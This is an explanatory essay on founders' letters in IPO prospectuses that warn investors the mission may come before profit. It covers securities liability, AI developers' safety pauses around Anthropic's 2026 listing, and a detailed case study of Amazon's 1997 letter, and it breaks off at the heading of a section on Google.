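# Founders' letters that warn investors the mission may come before profit, and how those warnings held up

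## What a prospectus is and where founders speak in it

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must first publish a disclosure document called a prospectus. Lawyers write most of it, but since 2004 many technology founders have included a signed letter, and some have used it to warn future shareholders that the company may give up profit to pursue long-term goals or a mission. A founder who has told investors to expect a costly decision may find that decision easier to take, or harder to avoid. The founder may also cite the letter years later, when shareholders complain about something it didn't really cover, or everyone may have forgotten the letter by then.

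### How a company reaches the market

The company first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes two parts. The first is the prospectus, which must go to everyone who receives an offer or buys. The second contains exhibits and further information that the company must file but need not give to investors. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for people considering investing in an IPO, lists the main contents of a prospectus as a summary, followed by the risk factors, the planned use of the money, the dividend policy, management's account of the financial results, a description of the business and its leaders, and audited financial statements.

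SEC staff read the draft and send comments, and the company revises it. The staff look for disclosure that is missing, unclear or inconsistent with the rules. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the company and others who prepared the filing remain responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, includes the standard statement on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". Meanwhile, the investment banks underwriting the sale gauge investors' interest and recommend a price. Once the company has dealt with the comments, the staff declare the registration statement effective and the sale can go ahead. The company then reports quarterly on Form 10-Q and yearly on Form 10-K.

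During this time, known as the quiet period, securities law limits what the company may say about itself outside the prospectus. In 2004, Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* that the SEC thought broke the rules, according to the CNET article *Four ways Google changed tech IPOs* (2014). The prospectus is therefore the obvious place for founders to address investors directly. *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped*, a Battelle Media blog post from the day Google first filed, interprets the founders' letter as partly a way of answering questions that they could not answer in the months ahead.

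### The letter, the risk factors and the charter

A company that thinks it may one day delay a product it considers unsafe can tell investors so in a founder letter, in the risk factors or in its charter, and the choice makes a large legal difference.

Founders use the letter to state their intentions. No rule requires the letter or prescribes its contents, and shareholders ordinarily cannot sue to make the founders carry those intentions out. But a letter inside the prospectus is part of the registration statement. Google's founders asked investors to read their *Founders' IPO Letter* "in conjunction with the rest of this prospectus". A false statement of material fact in such a letter (one that a reasonable investor would care about) exposes the company to the same legal claims as a false sales figure.

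A risk factor describes the delay as something that could cost investors money. Item 105, which FindLaw reproduces as *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The company must describe each risk in plain English under its own subheading and explain how it affects the company or its shares. The regulation discourages generic risks, and a company that includes them must put them at the end. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

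Few companies keep their risk factors short. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled that when the agency extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what kept management up at night. He complained that they instead got "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He explained that the section may serve both to inform investors and to supply a defence in court, because judges are less willing to find a forecast misleading when specific warnings surround it. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* leans toward the second purpose, advising companies to introduce their risk factors as management's beliefs and opinions about the future, with no factual assertions about the past.

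Atkins suggested a rule that would shield companies from liability for leaving out publicized events likely to affect most businesses. Krysa (2026) pointed out in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* that no formal rulemaking had begun, and that omissions from the risk factors section have long led to lawsuits. Even if the SEC adopted the idea, it would give little protection to the company with the unsafe product, because a decision to hold back its own product is a risk highly specific to that company.

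The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the only one of these texts that binds future directors. Shareholders can sue if directors don't obey it, and in Delaware an amendment generally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The charter also fixes voting rights, including any dual-class shares, which give founders more votes than their economic stake would. The prospectus describes the charter and includes its full text as an exhibit. Anthropic's charter makes the company a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected, and a stated public benefit. A sentence about the good of humanity therefore has a legal effect in that charter that it would not have in a letter.

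### Who can sue over a false prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) gives buyers their strongest legal claim. A buyer must show that the registration statement, when it became effective, contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. The buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive or, in most cases, that the buyer relied on the statement. Buyers must prove reliance only if they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least the first twelve months after the effective date, and even then they don't have to prove that they read the registration statement.

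The possible defendants include everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, the underwriters, and accountants and other experts for the parts they certified. All of them except the company can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and that they believed, with good reason, that the text was true. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake.

Investors cannot recover anything they paid above the offering price. If an investor pays $100 in the market for a share that the company offered at $80, and the share is worth $60 when the suit begins, the investor can claim $20. The defendants can reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had other causes, such as a general market decline.

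For founder letters, the timing rules may matter most. Under Section 11, the document must be true on its effective date, so a prospectus does not become false if founders meant what they wrote but changed their minds two years later. A buyer must also sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or would have with reasonable diligence, and within three years of the offering. A mission can easily take more than three years to start costing a company serious money.

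A buyer who knew the truth at the time of purchase cannot recover, which gives companies a good reason to warn. A company cannot ask investors to sign away their rights under the Act, because the Act voids any provision that binds a buyer to waive compliance with it. In September 2025, however, the SEC stopped holding up offerings by companies that require shareholders to arbitrate their claims, though Delaware, as Atkins noted, had prohibited such clauses for federal securities claims that summer.

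Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act covers the sale itself. A buyer can sue the person who sold the shares by means of a prospectus or an oral communication that contained a material untruth or a misleading omission. The buyer must not have known of it, but again need not prove intent. The seller can avoid liability by showing that it did not know and, with reasonable care, could not have known. A successful buyer returns the shares and gets back the purchase price with interest, less any income received, or gets damages if the buyer has already sold the shares. The Supreme Court has confined this provision to public offerings, so investors in private offerings cannot use it.

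Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers most of what a company says after its IPO, including in annual reports, earnings calls and interviews. Both buyers and sellers of shares can sue under it. But the plaintiff has much more to prove: a material misstatement or misleading omission, made with intent to deceive or with severe recklessness, in connection with a purchase or sale, on which the plaintiff relied and which caused an economic loss. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance on the theory that the market price already reflects public statements. State of mind is the hardest element to prove, because a chief executive who repeats the founder letter's promises every year and believes them does not commit fraud if they turn out to be wrong.

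### What directors ordinarily owe shareholders

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as Amazon, Google and Facebook were when they listed. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and these are usually understood to require running it for the shareholders' long-term financial benefit. But courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors without a conflict of interest made in good faith, and no rule limits how many years an investment may take to pay off.

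So a company can give up profit now because it expects more later without conflicting with the directors' duty. But if directors give up money for a mission and never expect it back, they need to link the decision to the shareholders' interest or have a legal form, such as the PBC, that lets them weigh other things. Google's founders wrote that they might do good things with no obvious near-term return, and in the same letter accepted that "our duty is to advance our shareholders' interests". Directors already have much of the discretion that founders ask for in these letters, and a letter cannot grant them more.

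### From Buffett's owner's manual to the founder letter

The founders' letter takes its form from Warren Buffett, the investor who ran the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. In June 1996 he issued *An Owner's Manual*, a booklet for Berkshire's existing shareholders that was separate from any prospectus. It set out 13 principles that he had first written down at the time of a merger in 1983. The first begins, "Although our form is corporate, our attitude is partnership."

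Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, borrowed the title and credited Buffett in a footnote. Unlike Buffett, they put their manual in the prospectus, where investors could read it before buying shares. Lise Buyer, who worked on the offering, told CNET that "people howled at how ridiculous the idea was". Battelle Media described the letter as brave but close to hubris, and as "a pardon for future sins". Within a decade, such letters were so common that observers were surprised when the Chinese company Alibaba filed for its 2014 IPO without one from its co-founder.

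Passages in Quartz's *The Google founders' 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today* show that Buffett's imitators kept his practices but changed the reasons for them. Buffett refused to give earnings forecasts because he wanted no shareholder to have an edge over another. Page and Brin refused because short-term targets would serve shareholders poorly. When the craft marketplace Etsy filed to go public in 2015, its chief executive also refused, but cited the company's mission rather than shareholders' interests, saying forecasts were "misaligned with Etsy's mission".

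The main documents in this history, with the place where each appeared, are these:

| Date | Document | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Berkshire Hathaway's owner's manual | Booklet for existing shareholders |
| 1998 | Amazon's shareholder letter for 1997 | Annual report, after the IPO |
| 2004 | Google's founder letter | Prospectus |
| 2012 | Facebook's founder letter | Prospectus |
| From 2017 | Filings of listed PBCs | Prospectuses, with the public benefit in the charter |
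| From 2019 | OpenAI's warnings to investors | Papers for private investors |
| 2026 | Anthropic's S-1 | Prospectus |

Amazon's letter and OpenAI's private warnings were never part of a registration statement, so Section 11 does not reach them.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19, after an offering at $83 a share that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, including the rocket company SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Underwriters usually place most IPO shares with institutions and wealthy clients, but up to 20% of Anthropic's went to ordinary individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in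 *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also plans to go public, though Kiplinger's *How to Read an IPO Prospectus* mentions talk of a delay until 2027.

AI developers have to explain to shareholders that they may pause, which earlier founders did not. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay, for safety reasons, in training a model, releasing it or serving it to customers. Google's founders asked for patience with uneven quarters and odd side projects while the advertising business carried on, but an AI developer that stops serving its main model stops selling its main product. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wrote that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urged investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had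 a different impression of the same filing, that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

The disclosure rules are also changing. By September 2026, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), comment periods had closed on a package of SEC proposals that includes semiannual reporting, and lawyers widely expected final rules soon. A company that reported every six months could pause releases for months before the cost appeared in its accounts. Under the three-year limit, Section 11 claims over Anthropic's prospectus will expire no later than November 2029.

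## How a warning to investors could constrain a company or excuse it

If a founder's warning still affects the company's conduct after shareholders can no longer sue over the prospectus, the reason is probably who owns the shares, what they paid for them, or what the founders would lose by backing down.

A warning constrains a company when it makes the company more likely to bear an avoidable cost in a situation the warning covers. It excuses the company when someone uses it, in court or in argument, to deflect blame or liability. The same warning can do both at different times, or neither.

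### Promises, permissions and attempts to choose shareholders

Suppose the founders of an AI developer expect that they may someday hold back a model they consider dangerous. They could write any of these sentences in their letter:

- A promise: "We will not release a model that fails our safety tests."
- A permission: "We may delay a release for safety reasons, and this could reduce our revenue."
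- A selection of shareholders: "If you would object to such a delay, please do not buy our shares."

The founders can break only the promise. If they release a model that failed its tests, anyone who knows the results can cite the promise against them. They can delay every model or none and still be consistent with the permission. The selection sentence doesn't commit them to anything, but it weakens any later complaint from investors who buy anyway.

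Founders' letters rarely distinguish clearly between postponing profit and forgoing it. *The Personal Touch of Founder's Letters in IPO Prospectuses*, the law firm Olshan's review of letters since Google's, describes two recurring tensions. The first is between the market's short-term expectations and the company's long-term plans, where the company postpones profit, giving up money now because it expects more later. The second is between profit and a social mission, where the company may forgo profit it never expects to recover. Investors can welcome postponed profit out of self-interest, so a founder who warns only of "long-term thinking" has not clearly told them that the company may forgo profit.

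The word "will" doesn't constrain a company much either. In a 2019 letter that Olshan quotes, the founders of the ride-hailing company Lyft said they would put the company's long-term health ahead of daily market movements. This is worded as a promise, but it is hard to think of an event that would prove they had broken it.

### Whether patient words bring patient shareholders

The argument that a warning constrains a company has three parts. Investors who dislike the warning stay away, which leaves the company with patient shareholders. Those shareholders bought at a price that already allowed for the cost of putting the mission first, so they have little reason to complain about it later. The founders have also said publicly what they will do and would lose their good reputation by doing otherwise. Patient shareholders and a fair price would make a costly decision easier, but only the risk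 to reputation would push a reluctant founder to make it.

According to the business magazine In Business, shareholders looking for long-term investments use companies' letters as a screen. Sarah Keohane Williamson and Ariel Babcock of FCLTGlobal, a group that promotes long-term investing, describe a "virtuous cycle" (quoted in CFA Institute, 2025). They say long-term disclosure attracts long-term investors, whose backing then gives managers the confidence to invest.

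Francois Brochet, Maria Loumioti and George Serafeim looked for such a link in earnings calls, where executives present results and take analysts' questions. According to *How a Short-Term Strategy Can Backfire* in strategy+business, they analysed more than 70,000 transcripts from 3,613 companies between 2002 and 2008. For each company, they divided the number of words about the near future, such as "quarter" and "month", by the number about the long run, such as "years" and "outlook". The average ratio was 1.48, or about three short-term words for every two long-term ones. Companies with higher ratios had fewer long-term investors and more volatile share prices.

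The link with ownership was modest. After the researchers adjusted for industry, size, profitability and other differences, a rise of one standard deviation in long-term ownership went with a fall of 0.08 in the ratio, about 12% of the ratio's standard deviation. They couldn't tell which caused the other, because language predicted ownership one to three years later and ownership predicted later language just as well. Companies that hired investor-relations advisers talked more about the long term in their prepared remarks, which are much closer to a founder letter, but not when they answered questions.

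Serafeim (2014), in *Integrated Reporting and Investor Clientele*, found somewhat better evidence that disclosure comes first. He studied how far 1,114 US-listed companies reported environmental and social data together with their financial results from 2002 to 2010. Companies that did this more had more "dedicated" investors, who hold shares for a long time, relative to "transient" ones, who trade often. Changes in reporting came before changes in ownership, though the statistical evidence for this was only moderate, and he found no significant evidence of the reverse.

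Two of his other results are less encouraging for a founder who relies on a single letter. The association was weaker at companies whose reporting had varied a lot from year to year, which suggests that investors respond more to a sustained practice than to one document. The reports were also fairly consistently associated with more dedicated investors, but with fewer transient ones in only some of his tests. A warning such as "Do not buy if you dislike this" depends on driving people away, and the evidence for that effect is weaker.

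Even a company that attracts patient owners may not behave differently. Serafeim cites earlier work in which managers were more likely to cut research spending to reverse a fall in earnings when transient investors owned much of the company. But CFA Institute reports a 2016 study that found no difference in long-term investment between companies that issued long-term forecasts and those that gave only short-term guidance. All of this research concerns patience about money, and an investor who will wait ten years for a larger profit may still object to a decision that gives up the profit permanently.

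### What a share price can absorb

Suppose investors would value the AI developer at $100 a share if it never delayed a model and at $80 if it did, and they put the chance of a delay at one in ten. If they believe the warning and weigh it correctly, they will pay $98. The $2 discount compensates them for the risk, so they can't fairly say the company cheated them if it later delays a model.

But the discount doesn't make the delay cheaper. When the company has a dangerous model, the founders' shares will still be worth $80 if they delay and $100 if they don't, as they would have been without the warning. Pricing in the risk can soften shareholders' complaints, but it gives the founders no new reason to delay, and founders without enough votes to withstand angry shareholders may still give way.

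Investors also probably don't price such warnings well. Choi (2023) argues in *Pricing Corporate Governance* that the IPO market cannot accurately price governance terms when the best arrangement differs from company to company and insiders know more than outsiders. Broughman (2025) argues that dual-class voting has no clear effect on shareholder value at the IPO. Investors may overlook it, or they may expect its benefits and drawbacks to cancel out. If a precise, legally binding voting rule has no clear effect on value, a paragraph about the mission probably won't have one either.

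### What founders lose by going back on their word

Corporate emissions targets are a useful comparison because companies announce them publicly with a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 never disclosed the outcome. Some of the 320 may have switched to a more ambitious target, but among those with absolute targets and published emissions, 63% would have missed their original targets.

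The media covered only three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant share-price reaction after a failure, and no significant worsening in media sentiment or environmental ratings. Announcing the target, however, had improved both sentiment and ratings. They describe this combination as an opportunity for a "free lunch".

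Reputation did seem to matter when companies were under public scrutiny. Those that drew media attention over their emissions met their targets more often. When articles named Kraft Heinz and FedEx as having missed their targets, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by about 6% and FedEx's by about 4%, relative to what the researchers would have expected. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are limited evidence, and it is troubling that they suffered for admitting failure.

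An AI developer that openly broke a safety promise would surely attract more attention than a food company that missed a carbon target. But outsiders would have to know that the model had failed its tests, and the developer may be the only one with the results. In a summary of *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang suggest that companies announce whether they met their targets on fixed dates, as they do with earnings. Founders' letters usually set no such dates, so founders can let a promise lapse without having to say so.

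Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, give another reason for doubt. Companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damaged reputation explains little of the decline. Share prices may not reflect some things founders care about, such as whether their engineers still trust them. Losing that trust could harm a mission-driven company more than any penalty investors impose.

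### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly make the sender better or worse off. Such a message can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company deciding whether to give an applicant a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing.

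Farrell and Rabin offer two tests of credibility. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A statement of intention should also be self-committing, meaning that the speaker has a reason to carry it out if the listener believes it.

"We will put safety before sales" is weak evidence of sincerity, because founders who don't mean it would still like customers, recruits and regulators to believe it. Being believed also doesn't reduce the money a company loses by holding back a finished model. "Do not buy if you dislike this" is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because founders who plan to chase quarterly profits gain little by turning away investors who want them to. That evidence is weaker if far more people want shares than the company can supply, because the founders can then offend some investors and still sell all the shares.

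A costly signal, meaning an action that someone with different intentions would lose too much by imitating, would be more convincing than a warning. In the economist Michael Spence's theory, for example, able workers can prove their ability through education that others would find too burdensome. Turning down a profitable contract and giving up a legal right that the founders would otherwise have kept are both costly signals.

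SEC staff review founders' letters in prospectuses, according to *A Letter From Our Founder*, a drafting guide from the law firm Cooley. According to Olshan, the staff have told companies to tone down or support hype, correct inconsistencies with other sections, and balance flattering figures with less impressive ones. But the risk of a lawsuit over a false statement comes mainly from promises. Founders who write "we will" without meaning it may have made a false statement, whereas "we may" is much harder to prove false. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "we may", although investors learn less from it.

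### What a permission can shelter

Suppose the developer's prospectus contains the sentence "We may delay a product when we judge that this serves our mission." The founders could cite it after holding back a dangerous model, but also after a delay caused by poor engineering, or after moving staff to a founder's pet project. Shareholders see the delay but usually not the reason for it. The more broadly the founders define the mission, the more of these decisions the sentence will cover.

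The same permission does not help a member of the public who wants the dangerous model held back, because it allows the founders to delay the release but does not require them to.

The warning does, however, make it harder for founders to blame shareholders, as executives sometimes do. If they told every investor that they might delay a model for safety reasons, they can't easily say afterwards that shareholders left them no choice, and a worried employee or director could remind them of the warning. Permission to put the mission first can constrain a company in this way, but only if someone inside is willing to bring it up.

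### How to judge a warning afterwards

For a retailer, a search engine or an AI developer, the same four questions help to establish what a warning did:

1. Did a situation covered by the warning arise?
2. What did acting on the warning cost?
3. Can the letter's effect be told apart from what the company would have done anyway?
4. Did anyone later use the letter as a defence?

If the mission and profit never conflicted, the warning remains untested, however sincere the founders were. If they did, what matters is how much the company expected its decision to cost when it made it. A company that gave up a year's profit on a project it expected to pay off many times over has shown patience, but not that it would put the mission first. Nor does a company show this by losing money on a project it expected to be profitable.

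Working out what the company would have done without the letter is the hardest part, because founders tend to write letters that describe how they already run their companies. The founder's convictions may lead to both the letter and a costly decision, in which case the company would have made the same decision without the letter. Better evidence of the letter's effect would be a change in conduct after it, a rival in the same position that had no such letter and took the easier course, or board minutes in which directors cited the letter while they were still undecided. Any of these would be much stronger evidence than a founder's recollection years later.

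If founders warned of safety delays in their letter and then delayed a model for safety, they can fairly cite that warning to an angry shareholder. This defence becomes suspect when their conduct falls outside what they described, or when they cite a mission that required no sacrifice from them at the time.

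## Amazon's 1997 letter and the promise to wait for profit

Amazon (1997) announced on May 14, 1997 that it was selling three million shares to the public at $18 each. It had been selling books online for less than two years and had never made an annual profit. In the risk factors of its *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997), the company predicted "substantial operating losses for the foreseeable future" and expected them to accumulate faster than before. It planned to use part of the money from the offering to cover them.

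Jeff Bezos, the founder and chief executive, explained the thinking behind these losses the following year, in a signed letter in the annual report for 1997. Because the letter was not in the prospectus, its first readers already owned shares. It could help them decide whether to keep their shares, but it came too late to help them decide whether to buy.

### What Bezos promised

Under the heading "It's All About the Long Term", Bezos wrote that Amazon would measure its success by the value it created for shareholders over the long run. He expected that value to come from leading the market. Four of his statements concern profit:

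- Amazon would invest for long-term market leadership rather than for short-term profitability or "short-term Wall Street reactions".
- If it had to choose between making its reported earnings look good and maximizing the present value of its future cash flows, it would "take the cash flows".
- It would make bold investments where it saw a good enough chance of an advantage in the market, and some of them would fail.
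- Shareholders should confirm that this approach was "consistent with your investment philosophy".

The first three are promises, and the fourth is an attempt to choose shareholders. But Bezos also promised to drop investments with poor returns and to balance growth against long-term profitability, so he could have used the letter to defend either spending more or cutting back.

Amazon reprinted the letter a year later. In Amazon's *1998 Annual Report* (1999), Bezos explained that the company had many new shareholders and was printing more than 200,000 copies, up from about 13,000. He suggested reading the long-term section twice to check that Amazon was "the kind of company you want to be invested in". Andy Jassy, who succeeded him as chief executive in 2021, attached the letter in April 2026, "as we have always done", according to Amazon, so the practice has lasted 27 years. The company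 repeats the advice about investment philosophy on its *Corporate governance* page.

Bezos wrote in Amazon's *2001 Annual Report* that the reprints also helped the company judge whether it had stayed true to its original goals, and he thought it had. Reprinting the letter every year makes it easier for others to check too.

The warnings probably didn't keep many impatient investors away. Slopen and Milliot (1998) reported in *Amazon* that the company had repeated its prediction of losses in its annual filing that spring. The shares had nevertheless risen from $18 to just over $85 in less than a year.

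### The losses and the crash

The losses came as predicted:

| Year | Net sales | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $148 million | −$31 million |
| 1998 | $610 million | −$125 million |
| 1999 | $1.64 billion | −$720 million |
| 2000 | $2.76 billion | −$1.41 billion |
| 2001 | $3.12 billion | −$567 million |
| 2002 | $3.9 billion | −$149 million |
| 2003 | $5.26 billion | +$35 million |

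By the end of 2001, Amazon had an accumulated deficit of $2.86 billion. Its shares fell more than 93%, from a high of $91.50 in the first quarter of 2000 to a low of $5.97 in the third quarter of 2001. Even at that low, an investor who had bought at the initial public offering, at a split-adjusted price of $1.50, still had about four times the original stake.

Bezos (2001) began *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* with "Ouch" and referred readers back to the long-term section of the 1997 letter. But he also named a short-term goal, a pro forma operating profit in the fourth quarter of 2001, as the company's top priority. (A pro forma figure leaves out some costs that standard accounting rules include.) Amazon had already closed a warehouse in Georgia and a customer service centre in Seattle in January 2001.

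This is the closest Amazon came to breaking its promise, and its debts probably explain much of the change. At the end of 2001 it had about $1 billion in cash and securities against $2.16 billion in long-term debt, and it had paid or accrued $139 million in interest that year. Bezos had asked shareholders to be patient, but Amazon was contractually obliged to pay its lenders. Amazon kept cutting prices while it pursued the target. In July 2001 it took 30% off books costing more than $20, and in January 2002 it introduced free shipping on orders over $99, which it expected to reduce its margins. It reached the target, with a pro forma operating profit of $59 million.

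Amazon would probably have behaved much the same without the letter. Before Bezos wrote it, the company had told investors in its prospectus to expect heavy losses, and his large shareholding would have made him hard to remove. The letter may have made the policy easier to explain to angry shareholders in 2001, but there is little sign that it changed the policy.

The letter would not have been much of a legal defence either, because investors who agreed to wait for profit had not agreed to accept false figures. Holders of Amazon's shares and debt filed several class actions in 2001, alleging that the company had made false or misleading statements about its inventories, financial condition and alliances with other companies, among other things. Amazon disputed the claims.

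### Cash first, then thin profits

Amazon's first full-year profit came in 2003, six years after the offering. Publishers Weekly (2004) reported net income of $35 million on $5.26 billion in revenue, less than one cent per dollar of sales. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for equipment and other capital spending, was $135 million in 2002 and $346 million in 2003, according to Amazon (2004). Amazon generated cash in 2002 despite reporting a loss, which fits its promise to put cash flow before reported earnings. This doesn't prove that Amazon gave up earnings to get the cash, since the timing of payments or costs that use no cash can also make the two figures differ.

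In 2025, by contrast, operating income rose from $69 billion to $80 billion while free cash flow fell from $38 billion to $11 billion, mainly because of spending on AI. Jassy planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 and told shareholders that much larger cash flows would follow. This was consistent with the 1997 letter, in which Bezos had promised to maximize the value of *future* cash flows. But that promise is hard to break, because it allows poor profits in one year and poor cash flow in another.

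Amazon's margins stayed thin for a long time. After the 2003 results, InternetNews' *Amazon* reported that the squeeze on margins would continue as part of Bezos's plan. As late as 2022, operating income was only 2.4% of revenue, though it rose to 6.4% in 2023 and 11.2% by 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was patience. A retailer may charge low prices to build customer loyalty, or because competitors would take its customers if it charged more.

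### The bets that paid and the ones that failed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, is the strongest example in the letter's favor. Three years after its commercial launch, its revenue was running at only $58 million a year. Jassy recalled that at a planning meeting in 2014, a senior leader asked colleagues to explain again why Amazon was in the business. AWS revenue then grew from $4.6 billion to $108 billion in ten years, according to Amazon, and reached $129 billion in 2025. Amazon also made a large bet on letting independent merchants compete with its own stock on its site. Their share of sales rose from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018, by Amazon's count.

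Other bets failed, including Amazon's significant stakes in Pets.com and living.com, which sold pet supplies and furniture online. Amazon lost heavily when both closed in 2000. Bezos told shareholders he had believed in a "land rush", in which companies had to claim each category of online shopping before someone else did, and had underestimated how much time there was. He had kept the promise to drop poor investments by refusing to put in more money to keep the two companies alive. Twenty-five years later, Jassy wrote that Amazon was in the middle of "this land rush" in AI.

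The letter allowed for both success and failure, since Bezos had said that some bets would fail. His later account is more useful to an investor than the warning because he named the failures, explained the mistake and admitted the loss, though he didn't say how large it was.

### Waiting for profit is different from giving it up

In Amazon's 1997 letter, Bezos asked shareholders only to accept postponed profit. Present value, a concept he used in the letter, makes the difference between postponed and forgone profit exact. An amount C that arrives in t years is worth C/(1+r)^t today, where r is the yearly return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

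Suppose r is 7% and Amazon can spend $100 on a project that will return $200 in ten years. That $200 is worth about $102 today, so shareholders gain about $2 even though the company reports a loss at first. Under Bezos's rule, Amazon should go ahead. Suppose instead that the project returned only $150 but also did the public $100 worth of good. The $150 is worth about $76 today, so shareholders lose about $24, and they won't recover it by waiting longer. Under the same rule, Amazon should turn the project down.

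Amazon could therefore keep its promise without asking shareholders to put anyone else's interests ahead of their own. Bezos denied that shareholders and customers would disagree for long. He wrote in the report for 2001 that "you can't do one without the other", and in his *2003 Letter to Shareholders* that their interests "are aligned" over the long term.

Jassy relied on the same idea in April 2026 when he described more than $4 billion of spending on rural deliveries and a satellite network for people without fast internet access. He wrote that Amazon could succeed for a long time without such investments, which sounds close to a mission, but he was also confident they would bring growth and a good return on capital.

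Amazon's record therefore provides little evidence about whether a company will keep a promise to forgo profit. Google's founders came closer to making such a promise in 2004. An AI developer could use Bezos's argument to justify delaying a release for three months to fix a fault, if it expected customers to reward it for reliability. The argument would justify never releasing a finished model only if the developer expected the release to cost more than withholding it.

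### The companies that ran out of time

People still read the 1997 letter because Amazon succeeded. If the company had gone bankrupt in 2001, it might now be an example of how founders excused their losses during the dot-com boom. Drawing lessons only from the companies that lasted is called survivorship bias.

Nobody seems to have counted how often companies that promised to put the long term first went on to succeed. A researcher would have to collect their letters and prospectuses, including those of forgotten companies, and follow what happened to each company. Some dot-com companies that failed might have needed only more time. Bezos wrote that Pets.com and living.com might have found enough customers "with a long enough financing runway", but investors stopped funding internet companies and both had to close.

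Amazon was an unusually well-informed backer because it sold online itself, yet it chose two companies that failed. Someone comparing founders' letters in 1999 would have had less information, and could have learned little from a promise of patience.

The objection weakens the popular conclusion that a founder who talks about the long term deserves the patience Amazon received, because shareholders of a failed company may have waited just as faithfully. It doesn't show that Amazon broke its word.

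### Long-term language and the people who bear the cost

Critics also object that talking about the long term can make harm to other people look like a step toward building something valuable. Jassy wrote in April 2026 that Amazon had to be able to "withstand criticism" during big changes, and recalled its old line about being "comfortable being misunderstood for long periods of time". That is reasonable advice for someone launching an unfashionable product, but a less reasonable response to a warehouse worker or a merchant who understands the company's conduct and objects to it.

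Bezos acknowledged in the 1997 letter that "it's not easy to work here", and presented the effort as part of building something important. In the letter for 2022, when the company was cutting thousands of office jobs, Amazon described its changes to spending as "preserving the long-term investments". An employee who loses a job doesn't necessarily share in the gain that shareholders may eventually receive for waiting.

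The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has brought three major cases that test the claim that everyone's interests align. In the first, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their consent and made cancelling difficult. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

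On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising auctions. They allege that Amazon told brands and merchants that auction winners would pay one cent more than the next-highest bid, but had secretly added surcharges since 2019. By 2024, according to the complaint, advertisers buying the main type of ad paid their own full bid about 80% of the time. The FTC quotes an Amazon employee as writing that "the benefit to Amazon comes at the cost of advertisers", which is hard to reconcile with Bezos's view of customers and shareholders. Amazon replied that the suit misunderstands how its auctions work and presents no evidence of harm to shoppers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sued by FTC Over Claims It Misled Advertisers on Pricing* (2026).

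The third case, which the FTC filed in 2023, accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly, partly by discouraging merchants from offering lower prices elsewhere. Three years later, merchants were complaining that Amazon's fees and policies had become even worse, according to *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026). Jassy wrote little or nothing about them in his letter that April, an omission that an independent analyst called "striking" in Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s annual letter to shareholders didn’t say* (2026). A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury starting March 29, 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). That date may change, since Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a related California case should push it back.

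## Google's 2004 letter and the promise to forgo short-term gains

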